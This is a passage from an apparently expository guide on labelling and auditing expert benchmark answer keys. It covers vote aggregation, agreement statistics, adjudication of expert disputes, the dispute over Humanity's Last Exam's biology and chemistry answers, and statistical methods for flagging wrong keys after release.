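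In tests on 490 items, including questions about state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions shown to dermatologists, and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a fairly even split of answers, so the rule usually chose the same answer as the majority. On the 290 items for which people stated their confidence, the rule made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

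The problem in the art study resembles the problem with specialists. For a work worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that most art is cheap, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. In effect, the surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

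For the river question, a chemist who notices the cold water might predict that most people will use the half-life at 20 °C. With 30 validators, her answer could win without a majority if it got more votes than the validators predicted. With three validators, each vote shifts the result by 33 percentage points, so a gap between votes and predictions means very little. Even with 50 questions and 30 people, only 40% of the simulated studies by Prelec and colleagues showed a significant advantage over majority voting.

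The rule also can't recover knowledge that nobody on the panel has. If no one thinks to ask about the river's temperature, there is no well-informed minority to find. The predictions become impractical when there are many possible answers. Someone predicting how others will rank *m* alternatives has to consider *m*! possible rankings, which is 120 for five alternatives (*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, 2021).

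It may still be worth asking for the prediction on a small panel, because a validator who expects to be outvoted and can name the mistake the others will make gives the makers something specific to check.

### Measuring agreement

Many datasets report how often their validators agreed, usually with a statistic that corrects for chance. Suppose two validators judge the same 100 component claims as sound or unsound:

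| | Second validator: sound | Second validator: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First validator: sound | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| First validator: unsound | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of claims that both put in the same category, here 80 + 4 = 84%. But two people who call nearly everything sound will often agree without looking at the claims. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both subtract the agreement expected by chance:

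coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Cohen's kappa* calculates chance agreement from each validator's own totals. Here, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.81 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.779, which gives a kappa of 0.28. *Krippendorff's alpha* pools the two validators' answers, of which 88% are "sound". Chance agreement is then 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.789, and alpha is 0.24. The full formula for alpha adds a correction for small samples, which makes little difference here. Alpha is lower than kappa because it counts the second validator's greater strictness as disagreement. It can also handle more than two validators and missing answers, which is useful when specialists check different sets of claims.

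Neither coefficient measures whether the answers are right. Two validators who always make the same mistakes would score 1.0, because correcting for chance does not remove agreement on wrong answers.

Accurate validators can also have a low kappa. If 95% of claims are sound and two validators are each independently right 90% of the time, their kappa is only about 0.25. (Passonneau and Carpenter give −0.05 for a similar case, but they use the 90% accuracy as the agreement rate, which would be 82%.) A low kappa may therefore be due to a set with few unsound claims, so it helps to check the table of counts before concluding that the validators are inaccurate.

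### Agreement before and after calibration

Agreement also depends on when it is measured. Wu, Rudman and colleagues (2026) collected 1,250 questions prompted by figures in scientific papers for *Multimodal QUD*. Researchers judged 708 of the questions, all about papers they had written, deciding, for example, whether a question mattered to the paper's argument and whether the figure and its caption could answer it. For 40 questions, two co-authors of the same paper judged separately. They then discussed the guidelines, and one adjusted their thresholds in a joint calibration pass.

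| Judgement | Agreement before | Kappa before | Agreement after | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the question matter to the paper's argument? | 75.0% | 0.50 | 97.5% | 0.95 |
| Can the figure and caption answer it? | 67.5% | 0.35 | 95.0% | 0.90 |

The kappa here is Randolph's version, which assumes chance would split the answers evenly. With two categories, it equals twice the agreement rate minus one, so it gives no information beyond the percentages. Cohen's kappa could have been much lower. If one author had said every question mattered and the other had said so for 75% of them, Randolph's kappa would be 0.50 and Cohen's would be zero.

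Most of the disagreements arose because one author was stricter than the other, and calibration is a sensible remedy for that. But one author changed their answers to match a shared standard, so the later figures don't show that two people working separately would agree 95% of the time. Since most questions in the set had only one expert judge, the earlier figures are probably a better guide to how much those labels depend on who gave them. A fairer test of the calibration would have the two authors judge a new batch of questions separately.

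The same caution applies to agreement that specialists reach by discussing a cross-field question.

### What to record

A label is much easier to reassess if the makers keep the judgements behind it. For the claim about the half-life, the record might look like this:

| Record | Chemist | Hydrologist | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before any discussion | Yes | No | No |
| Correct on settled chemistry claims | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
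| Stated confidence | 80% | 85% | 60% |
| Source used | Measurements in cold rivers | Handbook, value at 20 °C | Same handbook |

The experts' stated confidence is worth keeping even though the hydrologist's is higher than the chemist's. Over many claims, the makers can check whether each expert is right 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure, and so learn whose confidence is reliable.

The sources matter more here. If the hydrologist and the lawyer had judged independently, the probability of "yes" would be 62%. But both took the same figure from the same book, so their votes should count as little more than one, and the probability is closer to 79%. Someone who saw only the three votes on file would have no reason to prefer the higher probability.

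The makers should record that probability with the label, along with the assumptions behind it. If 100 claims each have a label that is 79% likely to be right, about 21 of those labels will be wrong, and a column of bare answers would not show this. The makers can also test the probabilities when a calculation or measurement later settles some of the claims. About four in five of the labels recorded at 79% should be right. If only three in five are, the makers have probably overestimated their validators' accuracy or treated shared mistakes as independent.

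## Settling disagreement between experts

A weighted vote turns conflicting answers into a label and a probability, but it doesn't show why the experts disagreed. Some disagreements can be resolved within minutes and others will remain unresolved when the project ends, so it helps to ask each expert for their reasons and find the cause before choosing how to settle the dispute.

### Why experts disagree

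| Cause | Example from the river question | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The hydrologist divides by 12 hours instead of 24 | Show each expert the other's working |
| A fact that one expert lacks | The lawyer knows that the limit changed last year, but the chemist is using the old one | Share the source |
| An ambiguous question | One expert takes "water at the intake" to mean river water, another treated water | Reword the question and ask again |
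| A difference of convention | The chemist's "concentration" counts only dissolved solvent, while the regulator's also counts solvent stuck to particles | Name the convention in the question |
| An open scientific dispute | Specialists disagree about how much solvent the riverbed later releases, and no measurement settles it | Mark the item uncertain, or rewrite it so the answer doesn't depend on the dispute |

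A majority vote doesn't distinguish between the reasons experts give different answers. If five validators read an ambiguous question one way and four read it the other way, the vote records the more popular reading. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) therefore uses different interventions for ambiguity and for disagreement.

When two experts follow different conventions, one of them can look incompetent. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests AI systems that imitate a tumour board, and two oncologists labelled 50 of its cases. One matched the test's labels on all 50, the other on only 34. Of the 16 mismatches, 15 concerned whether a case contained enough information or how to optimise the treatment. The paper suggests that the oncologists may have differed in clinical judgement, or that one applied the study's definitions strictly while the other followed preferred clinical practice. If the second explanation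 is right, a third oncologist's vote would only show which approach is more common.

Ambiguity in a question is worth checking for early because the question's writer can fix it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI-written medical answers met set criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. The odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. When the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, the odds were the same as when there was no uncertainty.

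Open disputes may still harm an answer key. The physicians were judging responses, and they could all approve one that admitted the evidence was unclear. Missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation was specific to individual cases, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria predicted it well. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. People who make answer keys should therefore expect disputes with no obvious cause, and replacing the experts may not help.

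### Four ways to settle a dispute

The quickest way to settle a disagreement is to appoint a senior arbiter. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators separately answered questions about cancer patients' records. When their answers differed, or only one of them had answered, a senior haematologist read the same record up to the same cut-off date and decided. The researchers dropped a question if neither annotator could answer it, or if the haematologist couldn't. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, senior ophthalmologists settled differences between people grading photographs of the eye. This method takes only one extra judgement per dispute, but the label depends on one person's opinion about an item on which two experts have already disagreed.

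Experts can also discuss the item until they agree. *Large language models for pneumonia detection in radiology reports via text analysis* describes a three-round version. Experts first judged radiology reports individually, and different experts then judged the same reports. If the judgments from the two rounds differed, experts from different disciplines discussed the report and reached a joint decision.

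Some panels discuss cases without first recording each expert's separate judgement. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five clinicians discussed 110 images together and were instructed to reach a unanimous diagnosis for each. The researchers kept no individual ratings, so nobody can now tell whether all five agreed on an image at once or one clinician persuaded the other four.

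In the *Delphi method*, experts exchange arguments over several rounds, and a facilitator summarises their positions after each one. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues adapted this for sleep recordings, without a facilitator, in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019). They divided 36 sleep technologists into panels of three. Each technologist first assigned every 30-second stretch of a recording to one of five sleep stages. The panel members then took turns reviewing the stretches they disagreed on. The reviewer could see the others' labels and reasons but not their names. For each decision, the reviewer had to cite a rule and state how far the recording met the rule's conditions.

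The panels initially disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 stretches, or 44%. After each member had reviewed them once, 37% of those disputes remained, leaving about one in six of all stretches without an agreed label.

The remaining procedure, review with the author's rebuttal, resembles academic peer review, and HLE's organisers used it. An auditor tried to solve the question in full and reported any apparent error, and the organisers passed the report between the auditor and the question's author until everyone agreed. The author may know of evidence that nobody else has found, but also has a reason to defend the question, especially when prize money or co-authorship depends on it. It seems safer to require a rebuttal that others can check, such as a page reference or a derivation, and to have someone other than the author judge it.

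All four procedures normally start only when someone disagrees, so they miss errors that everyone overlooks. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had annotators check chatbots' answers to medical questions for factual errors, one section at a time. Adjudicators then reviewed 834 sections, including 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged, and found errors in most of the 834. An individual annotator had caught only 21% of the errors, judged by the medical experts' decisions. This is another reason to recheck undisputed items on which strong models give a different answer.

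### Whether discussion improves accuracy

As with the lung-disease boards described earlier, greater agreement after a discussion doesn't prove greater accuracy. Testing accuracy requires an independent way to know the truth, which medical studies often lack. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* examined 44 studies of AI systems for detecting inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the reference answer was an expert's reading of the same image the AI system received. Only six checked the diagnosis independently at the time, five with a three-dimensional scan and one with a tissue sample.

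Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, measured whether labels were reproducible. Six radiologists examined 1,100 chest X-rays for six kinds of finding, first alone and then in two panels of three that discussed their disagreements online. Taking each panel's majority vote improved agreement for all six findings, but discussion improved it further for only some.

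Agreement between two panels that have never spoken is better evidence than agreement within one panel, but it still doesn't establish accuracy.

The most direct evidence that argument improves accuracy comes from non-specialists. Schaekermann and colleagues report that Drapeau and colleagues had online workers exchange written arguments about a language task. The workers' answers matched a reference standard better than answers combined by statistical methods, and a later experiment found a further gain from live discussion. Among specialists, Krause and colleagues found that those who discussed photographs of the retina detected more cases of eye disease than a majority vote did. However, researchers often use such discussions to set the reference standard, and a comparison against that standard would automatically favour discussion.

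None of this tests specialists from different fields who have to combine their parts of an answer. Discussion seems more likely to help there, because each specialist knows facts that the others don't. How much it would help is unknown, and it could also spread one specialist's mistake to the rest.

In Cecil and Freedman's procedure, each medical expert judged a section, read the comments of the annotators and GPT-5, and then revised the judgement. Some experts who had initially seen no error changed their minds. Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could cause such a change, which is another reason to record why experts change their minds.

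Written discussions can also help people learn from their labeling errors. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten eye-care professionals who weren't specialists learned which of their labels were wrong. Those who also read specialists' discussions of the cases better understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis.

### The influence of rank

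Before building their anonymous system, Schaekermann and colleagues watched three sleep technologists discuss disputed recordings in person. The discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant member, or the one who seemed most expert. A later moderated video session had a similar problem. The researchers therefore hid the experts' names and backgrounds and switched to written comments. In a pilot of the new system, the comments dealt mostly with the classification rules.

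This is a reason to be cautious about open discussion, but it is weak evidence of how open discussion affects labels. The same three people took part in both sessions, and the researchers didn't report how many labels had changed because of rank or compare anonymous and open discussion of the same recordings.

Anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to give way. A dispute counted as resolved when all three labels matched, so if the first two reviewers agreed, the last could end the dispute by adopting their label.

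When experts disagree on a cross-field question, the makers of the answer key could show each expert's field while hiding their name, employer and seniority. If one anonymous comment gives the half-life as four days and another gives it as two, it helps to know which one came from the chemist.

### Who can settle a dispute between fields

A senior haematologist can settle a disagreement between two haematologists because all three know the same subject. For the river question, a senior chemist would be a good judge of a disputed half-life but not of how the law averages concentrations. They might also assume that the chemists' definition of concentration is correct.

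The first step is to find the exact claim in dispute. If it belongs to one field, a specialist in that field who hasn't worked on the item can settle it. If it concerns the step that joins two fields, it helps if whoever supplies a figure explains what it covers and whoever uses it explains what the calculation requires. For example, a chemist might explain that a figure covers only dissolved solvent, and a lawyer that the legal limit applies to everything in an unfiltered sample. They can then agree that the figure needs converting before anyone compares it with the limit, and neither has to overrule the other.

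An arbiter may still have to confirm that the conversion is right. The arbiter should not be the item's integrator, who would be judging their own work. Two new specialists, one from each of the disputed fields, could arbitrate together, and both would have to accept the final derivation. A third person can run the meeting and make sure both specialists answer the objections, but shouldn't have a casting vote on the science. If the specialists can't agree, the item stays uncertain.

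The choice of arbiter can change the labels. Cecil and Freedman had medical experts and professional fact-checkers judge the same sections. The experts drew on their training, while the fact-checkers had to find published evidence. Experts and fact-checkers disagreed on about 27% of sections, and in two-thirds of those cases only the medical expert saw an error.

Adjudicators of the same kind also disagreed. In smaller sets of sections that two people had judged, medical experts disagreed on 19% and fact-checkers on 33%. Some of these differences may be slips, such as wrong clicks, which the study could not separate from real disagreements. Still, a test set that used only one kind of adjudicator would have hidden a lot of uncertainty.

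An AI model knows something about every field, but its decisions about cases that divide experts are hard to check. In *AcuityBench* (2026), researchers showed GPT-5.4 how physicians had disagreed about the urgency of 217 medical cases, and the model changed its own answer in 70 of them. Where one answer had the most votes, the model's final label still differed from it 47% of the time, so the model was not simply following the vote. But these cases have no settled answer, so nobody can tell whether its changes were improvements. In an oversight experiment, a key decided by a model may also contain the same mistakes that the experiment is supposed to detect.

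### The dispute over HLE's biology and chemistry answers

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed errors in HLE's biology and chemistry answers while testing an agent on the questions, and published an audit in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how it used an agent called Crow and independent specialists to check all 321 text-only questions in these subjects. Published work supported about 50% of the answers and directly contradicted about 30%. The other 20% were "nuanced", meaning that the verdict could depend on interpretation.

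FutureHouse's more precise figure for the contradicted answers was 29% (±3.7 percentage points), or about 93 questions. An answer can contradict a published paper and still be right, and FutureHouse's examples show several different kinds of dispute. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* went further than FutureHouse's finding by reporting these answers as incorrect or misleading.

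One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. HLE's answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that physicists have made only five atoms of it and that nobody has measured its properties. Theory predicts it would be a solid, and some chemists doubt it would behave like a noble gas. Published lists of the noble gases on Earth, including one from 2002, leave it out.

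This dispute is partly about convention, since oganesson is a noble gas by its place in the periodic table but perhaps not by its behaviour. It is also about wording, because "terrestrial matter" may or may not include a few atoms made in a laboratory. Experts on both sides can know all the facts and still disagree about the answer. Adding "naturally occurring" to the question would rule out oganesson and largely settle the dispute.

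Another question asks how long someone may use a single-dose ampule (a small sealed container of medicine) after opening it in a sterile environment. HLE's answer is one hour, based on a standard from the United States Pharmacopeia. FutureHouse read the one-hour limit as applying only to single-dose vials and concluded that an ampule must be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. This is a factual dispute about what the standard said on a particular date, so a pharmacist with the right edition should be able to settle it.

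A third question is about what adult snakeflies eat. HLE's answer is nectar, and the question's author wrote that several papers had recorded this. FutureHouse found none, though it acknowledged that a search could miss one. The author could settle this by naming one of the papers, which is a good reason to include a rebuttal from the author in the review.

### How HLE's authors replied

HLE's authors revised their preprint by September 2025 and published their answer in *Nature* in January 2026. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives three figures of its own:

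| Figure | Questions | How they counted |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | The public set, estimated from audits | Auditors, authors and organisers discussed each reported error until they agreed |
| About 18% | A subset in biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers examined the questions |
| 25% | The same subset | One dissenting expert was enough to flag a question |

The first figure comes from two audits, in each of which students from leading American universities tried to solve a sample of 200 questions. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised questions with faults similar to those it had found, such as answers that relied on rounded numbers. The final estimate comes from the second sample, and with 200 questions, sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 10% to 20%.

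The name "expert disagreement rate" is confusing. If the participants discussed each reported error until they agreed, the 15.4% may consist largely of questions they all accepted were faulty, which would make it closer to an error rate. The paper doesn't explain exactly which outcomes it counted.

On the biology, chemistry and health subset, changing the counting rule raises the figure from 18% to 25% for the same questions. To see how this can happen, suppose 15% of the keys are wrong and three reviewers examine each key independently. Each reviewer also wrongly objects to 5% of the correct keys, perhaps because they don't know of an obscure paper. The table shows the share of all questions that each rule would flag.

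| Rule for flagging a question | Each reviewer spots 80% of wrong keys | Each reviewer spots 40% of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer objects | 27% | 24% |
| At least two object | 14% | 6% |
| All three object | 8% | 1% |

The true error rate is 15% in every case. If reviewers are strong, requiring one objection flags nearly all the wrong keys, but almost half of the flagged questions have correct keys. Requiring two objections gives an estimated error rate that is about right for strong reviewers and far too low for weak ones. Which rule to use depends on the purpose, since one objection is a good reason to recheck a question but not to call its key wrong.

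The counting rule also explains much of the gap between FutureHouse's figure for these subjects, 29%, and HLE's, 18%. If a single objection is enough to count against an HLE answer, the gap falls from 11 percentage points to four. The remaining difference is hard to interpret because HLE's subset included health and the two groups used different standards of evidence.

FutureHouse's "nuanced" category has an even larger effect on its total, since counting those questions as flawed would raise the figure to about half. One reason to count them is that HLE asked for questions with one objectively correct answer. However, a reader who interprets a question as its author did may find the answer sound.

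### What each side could miss

A literature search can find only published evidence, so it can miss support for answers that come from contributors' own experiments and be misleading on questions that ask only for the most plausible option. It can also support a wrong key. FutureHouse found presentation slides that could lead a search agent to the one-hour answer for the ampule, which FutureHouse believed was incorrect.

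HLE's audits had different weaknesses. Students who can solve a graduate-level problem may not know the literature that contradicts its answer. In the later review, authors' rebuttals could show that a challenged question was sound, but they could also pressure a reviewer who was right into giving up. The published figures don't show how many objections reviewers dropped because the author produced new evidence and how many they dropped because they gave up. That breakdown would be a better indication of the quality of the process than the difference between 18% and 25%.

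Both groups also had an interest in the result. FutureHouse builds literature-search agents, so using one to find many errors helps promote it. Wrong answers in a benchmark would also unfairly lower the scores of FutureHouse's systems. HLE's authors include the test's designers and question writers, whose work looks better with a low error rate. In *Nature*, they declared no competing interests.

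These interests don't show that either side was wrong. FutureHouse published examples that others can check, and the HLE paper reports the less flattering 25% as well as the 18%. A more convincing audit would give a random sample of the disputed questions to specialists whom neither side had chosen. They would answer before seeing the key, then read FutureHouse's evidence and the question author's rebuttal.

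### When to mark an item uncertain

More discussion won't settle everything. Duggan and colleagues's radiologists resolved most disagreements within two rounds, but the sleep panels left more than a third of theirs unresolved after three. Continuing until everyone agrees rewards patience, and the busiest expert may be the first to give in. It is better to set a limit before starting. A workable rule for cross-field items might be:

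1. Check whether the disagreement changes the final answer. If one chemist puts the solvent's half-life at 3.6 days and another at 4.4, the river question's answer is still "yes". The item can stay, with both values on record.
2. Have the experts exchange their working and sources. If the question turns out to be ambiguous, reword it and test it again.
3. Hold two rounds of review, and add a third only if the second produced new evidence.
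4. Mark the item uncertain if an expert still has a specific objection that affects the answer and that no available source, calculation or measurement resolves. Also mark it if the label's estimated probability remains below a threshold set in advance, such as 90%.

Asking for a specific objection prevents one expert from vetoing an item on instinct. The earlier claim about the half-life has a probability of 79%, which is below the 90% threshold, so the item would remain uncertain until someone measured the rate in cold, moving water. A lower threshold would keep more items but allow more wrong keys.

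The makers should keep each expert's final position and say what evidence would settle the dispute. The item can then return to the main set if that evidence appears. (HLE-Verified, a later revision of HLE, also has a separate group of uncertain items.)

### What is lost by dropping disputed items

Removing the items on which experts disagree is simpler than settling the disagreement. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three ophthalmologists graded 1,001 eyes, and the researchers excluded any eye that received three different grades. This avoids scoring a system against an arbitrary label, but the excluded eyes were probably among the hardest to grade.

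Deleting disputed items could change a cross-field test even more. Suppose 60 of a test's 100 items have easy joining steps and 40 have difficult ones. If experts dispute 10% of the easy items and half of the difficult ones, deletion leaves 54 easy items and 20 difficult ones. The difficult share falls from 40% to 27%, even though the difficult items are the ones for which the makers needed several kinds of expertise.

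Labels that all the annotators agree on can still be wrong. Cecil and Freedman first scored GPT-5 only on sections with unanimous labels, and 2% of the errors it reported matched them. After medical experts settled the disputes, 90% matched. Part of this change came from restoring the disputed sections, and part from experts overturning unanimous labels. GPT-5 also had an advantage, because the sections for review were chosen partly from its own reports. Even so, anyone who trusted only the unanimous labels would have concluded that GPT-5 was almost useless at finding errors.

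FutureHouse's vetted subset, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, could have a different bias. It contains questions whose answers were supported by both human experts and Crow, a literature-search agent. If only supported answers qualified, about half of the 321 questions would remain, and they would tend to be ones that such an agent can confirm. The subset may have much cleaner keys, but it would be a weaker test of knowledge that is hard to find in print.

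An alternative is to keep uncertain items out of the main score and publish them separately, as *AcuityBench* does with its 217 ambiguous cases. An experimenter can then repeat the analysis with those items included, scoring them first by one disputed answer and then by the other. If the conclusion stays the same, the experimenter can use the result without settling the dispute.

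## Finding and repairing errors after release

Once a test set is public, dozens of AI models will soon have tried every question, and their answers give its makers new evidence about the answer key. This evidence is most useful for choosing which questions to recheck. By the earlier estimate, a mixed team costs about $225 per cross-field question, so rechecking 1,000 of them would cost $225,000. With a tenth of that budget, auditors can recheck 100, and they should choose those whose listed answers are most likely to be wrong.

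### When strong models disagree with the key

The simplest signal of a possible error is a strong model's answer that differs from the recorded one. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from fifteen older test sets to several leading models and inspected every question where at least one model disagreed with the key. They corrected the key where only the key was wrong, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One removed question gives the number of cattle stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end. From a sample of 300 questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they removed 26 and corrected the answer to one.

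Faults in the test set caused 77% of the models' apparent errors on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, 48% on GSM8K and only 5% on the high-school maths questions in MMLU. These shares are the closest figures to a confirmation rate, so the yield of this kind of audit depends heavily on the test set. Vendrow and colleagues could inspect the questions themselves because the hardest were high-school maths, but they expect harder sets to need expensive experts.

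The method misses every wrong key that all the models reproduce. It also flags too many questions on a hard test, where the models themselves make many mistakes. One remedy is to flag a question only when two models give the same answer and it differs from the key. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026), a review of automated checks, describes a test of this rule by Gérard and colleagues on 87 entries in clinical pharmacology. The reported percentages correspond to 11 flags, of which six were correct. But 17 entries had flaws, so the rule missed 11 of them. The numbers are small, but the result suggests that an auditor who checks only questions flagged this way could miss most of the flaws.

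### Patterns across many models

An auditor who has results from many models can also check which ones match the key on each question. On a sound question, models that score well on the whole test should match the key more often than models that score badly. If the weak models match the key and the strong ones don't, the key is worth rechecking.

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into three statistics. The first is the correlation between success on a question and the total score. The second is the question's average correlation with the other questions. The third compares the question's links to the other questions with what chance would produce. The paper proves that none of the three should be negative if the total score captures all the information in the results about a model's ability. A negative or unusually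 low value is therefore a reason to check the question.

They used the second statistic to pick 50 questions from each of nine test sets. The reviewers included a native Thai speaker for a set of Thai exams, two licensed medical professionals, and a psychologist who specialises in maths assessment. For some of the factual questions, they relied on public sources such as Wikipedia instead. The reviewers found real flaws in 42 of the 50 questions (84%) from one test set, and in fewer from each of the others.

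Not all of these flaws were in the answer key. In one GSM8K question, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". When Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, people who checked its work found that about 30% were invalid and that grading problems caused 93% of those cases. An auditor who finds such a fault should fix the grading program, not the key.

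Truong and colleagues' reviewer also found 16 flawed GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed, though some of these may be grading faults, which Vendrow's audit didn't count. The three statistics flagged different questions, and none found every known error. They also need a lot of data, and Truong and colleagues recommend results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations.

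Cross-field questions may break the assumption that one ability explains all the results. Truong and colleagues show that even when questions need several skills, two sound questions will correlate positively if no skill makes a correct answer less likely and models with more of one skill tend to have more of the others. The correlation can turn negative if the questions need very different skills and models that are good at one question's skills are bad at the other's. In a test that is mostly maths, the river question might look suspicious only because the models best at maths are worse at law. It seems safer to compare it with other questions that need similar skills, if the test has enough of them.

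### Item response theory

*Item response theory* comes from the study of human exams. It describes each question by a curve showing how likely a test taker is to match the key, depending on the test taker's ability. For a model with ability θ,

probability of matching the key = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, meaning the ability at which the curve is halfway up. The *discrimination*, *a*, controls how steep the curve is. The floor, *c*, is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, which is about 0.25 if it guesses among four options. The ceiling, *d*, is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the key, and for a sound question it should be close to 1.

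If the key is wrong, stronger models should be less likely to match it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* tests for this by fitting two curves to each question, one with its ceiling fixed at 1 and the other at 0. In an invented example, both curves have *a* at 2 and *b* at 0, while *c* is 0.25 for the first and 0.40 for the second.

| Model | Chance of matching the key, ceiling at 1 | Chance of matching the key, ceiling at 0 |
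|---|---|---|
| Weak (θ = −1) | 34% | 35% |
| Middling (θ = 0) | 63% | 20% |
| Strong (θ = 1) | 91% | 5% |

Suppose the weak model matches the key and the other two don't. The first curve gives this result a probability of 0.34 × 0.37 × 0.09, or about 1%, and the second gives it 0.35 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 27%. The second curve fits this result much better, so the question goes on the list for review. The audit first estimates ability from questions on which strong models do better than weak ones, so that faulty questions don't distort the ability scores.

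The audit applied this method to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven test sets, and flagged 874 of the questions. Excluding questions with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had wrong keys. Of all 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or debatable key.

But these figures come from GPT-5.4, which judged the questions after reading other models' arguments for each answer, and experts didn't confirm them. People who then looked at the top of the list found that GPT-5.4 had detected many real errors but had sometimes marked the key as correct when both answers were acceptable. The 95% therefore mostly measures how often a strong model's judgement agrees with a statistic based on other strong models' answers.

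A much simpler method, ranking questions by how often the ten strongest models missed the key, did nearly as well, with 91.5% in the top 200 instead of 95%. With only seven models, simple counting did slightly better than the curves. A small project can probably skip the curves and count how often its best models disagree with the key.

Both methods miss wrong keys that strong models agree with. Before fitting any curves, the audit also had to set aside 1,685 questions that every ordinary model answered in the same way, because the analysis depends on differences between models. All the models disagreed with the key on 27 of these questions, which the audit examined by hand. They agreed with the key on most of the rest, and the method cannot show whether those keys were right.

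### HLE-Verified

The largest repair of an expert-level test so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a revision of Humanity's Last Exam. It reviewed all 2,500 public questions and gave separate verdicts on the problem, the final answer and the explanation, because errors in each need different repairs. A clear problem with a wrong answer needs a new key, but if only the explanation is faulty, the key can stay.

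In the first stage, outside specialists judged each part valid or invalid. Several AI models also tried each question up to eight times, and a program compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then reviewed this evidence and kept a question only if the problem and answer both seemed sound and they saw no serious ambiguity. They kept 668 questions unchanged.

In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the problem, then the solution, then the answer. They could not change what the question was meant to test. Models suggested further repairs, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals into a final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The paper doesn't report how often the two teams proposed the same repair, which would have been a good measure of how much the new keys depend on who wrote them.

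The other 689 questions remain uncertain. Each has a label for the source of the uncertainty and a tag for the expertise needed to resolve it. For a cross-field question, such a tag should list every field involved and show whether the doubt is about a component claim or the step that joins the claims. Otherwise the next auditor may send the river question to a chemist when the doubt is about how the legal limit applies to the chemist's figure.

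Among the 1,832 questions that failed the first stage, the kind of trouble depended on the subject. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, reviewers found more than 92% of the problem statements valid but judged about 37% of the answers wrong. They found only 30% of the problem statements valid in physics, and even fewer in engineering and the humanities. They marked most of the rest as uncertain rather than faulty. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so in engineering and the humanities "uncertain" may mean mainly that nobody tried to repair the question.

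It would be a mistake to conclude from the 1,143 revisions that 46% of the keys were wrong. Many revisions changed only the explanation, which has no effect on scores. The models' results give a rough idea of how many. On questions whose problem or answer changed, the models' accuracy rose by an average of 34.4 percentage points. On the full set it rose by 9.0. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.0 / 34.4, or about 26% of the set. That would be about 650 of the 2,500 questions, so more than 40% of the revisions probably touched only the explanation. (The scores cover only questions without images, so the true share could differ.)

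Even 26% is well above the 15.4% that HLE's organisers estimated from their own audits. But the 26% figure includes changes to a problem's wording or notation, some of them minor. In computer science, 95% of the faults that reviewers recorded in problem statements concerned formatting or notation.

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on questions whose problem or answer changed. These ranges are about right, but some individual figures differ between the paper's text and its table. Claude Opus 4.5 gains 32.94 points on the changed questions in the text and 33.96 in the table, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gains 10.79 points overall in the text and 11.50 in the table. The paper refers to eight models, but the table lists seven. The table also shows identical scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking on the original questions, both overall and on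 the changed subset, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

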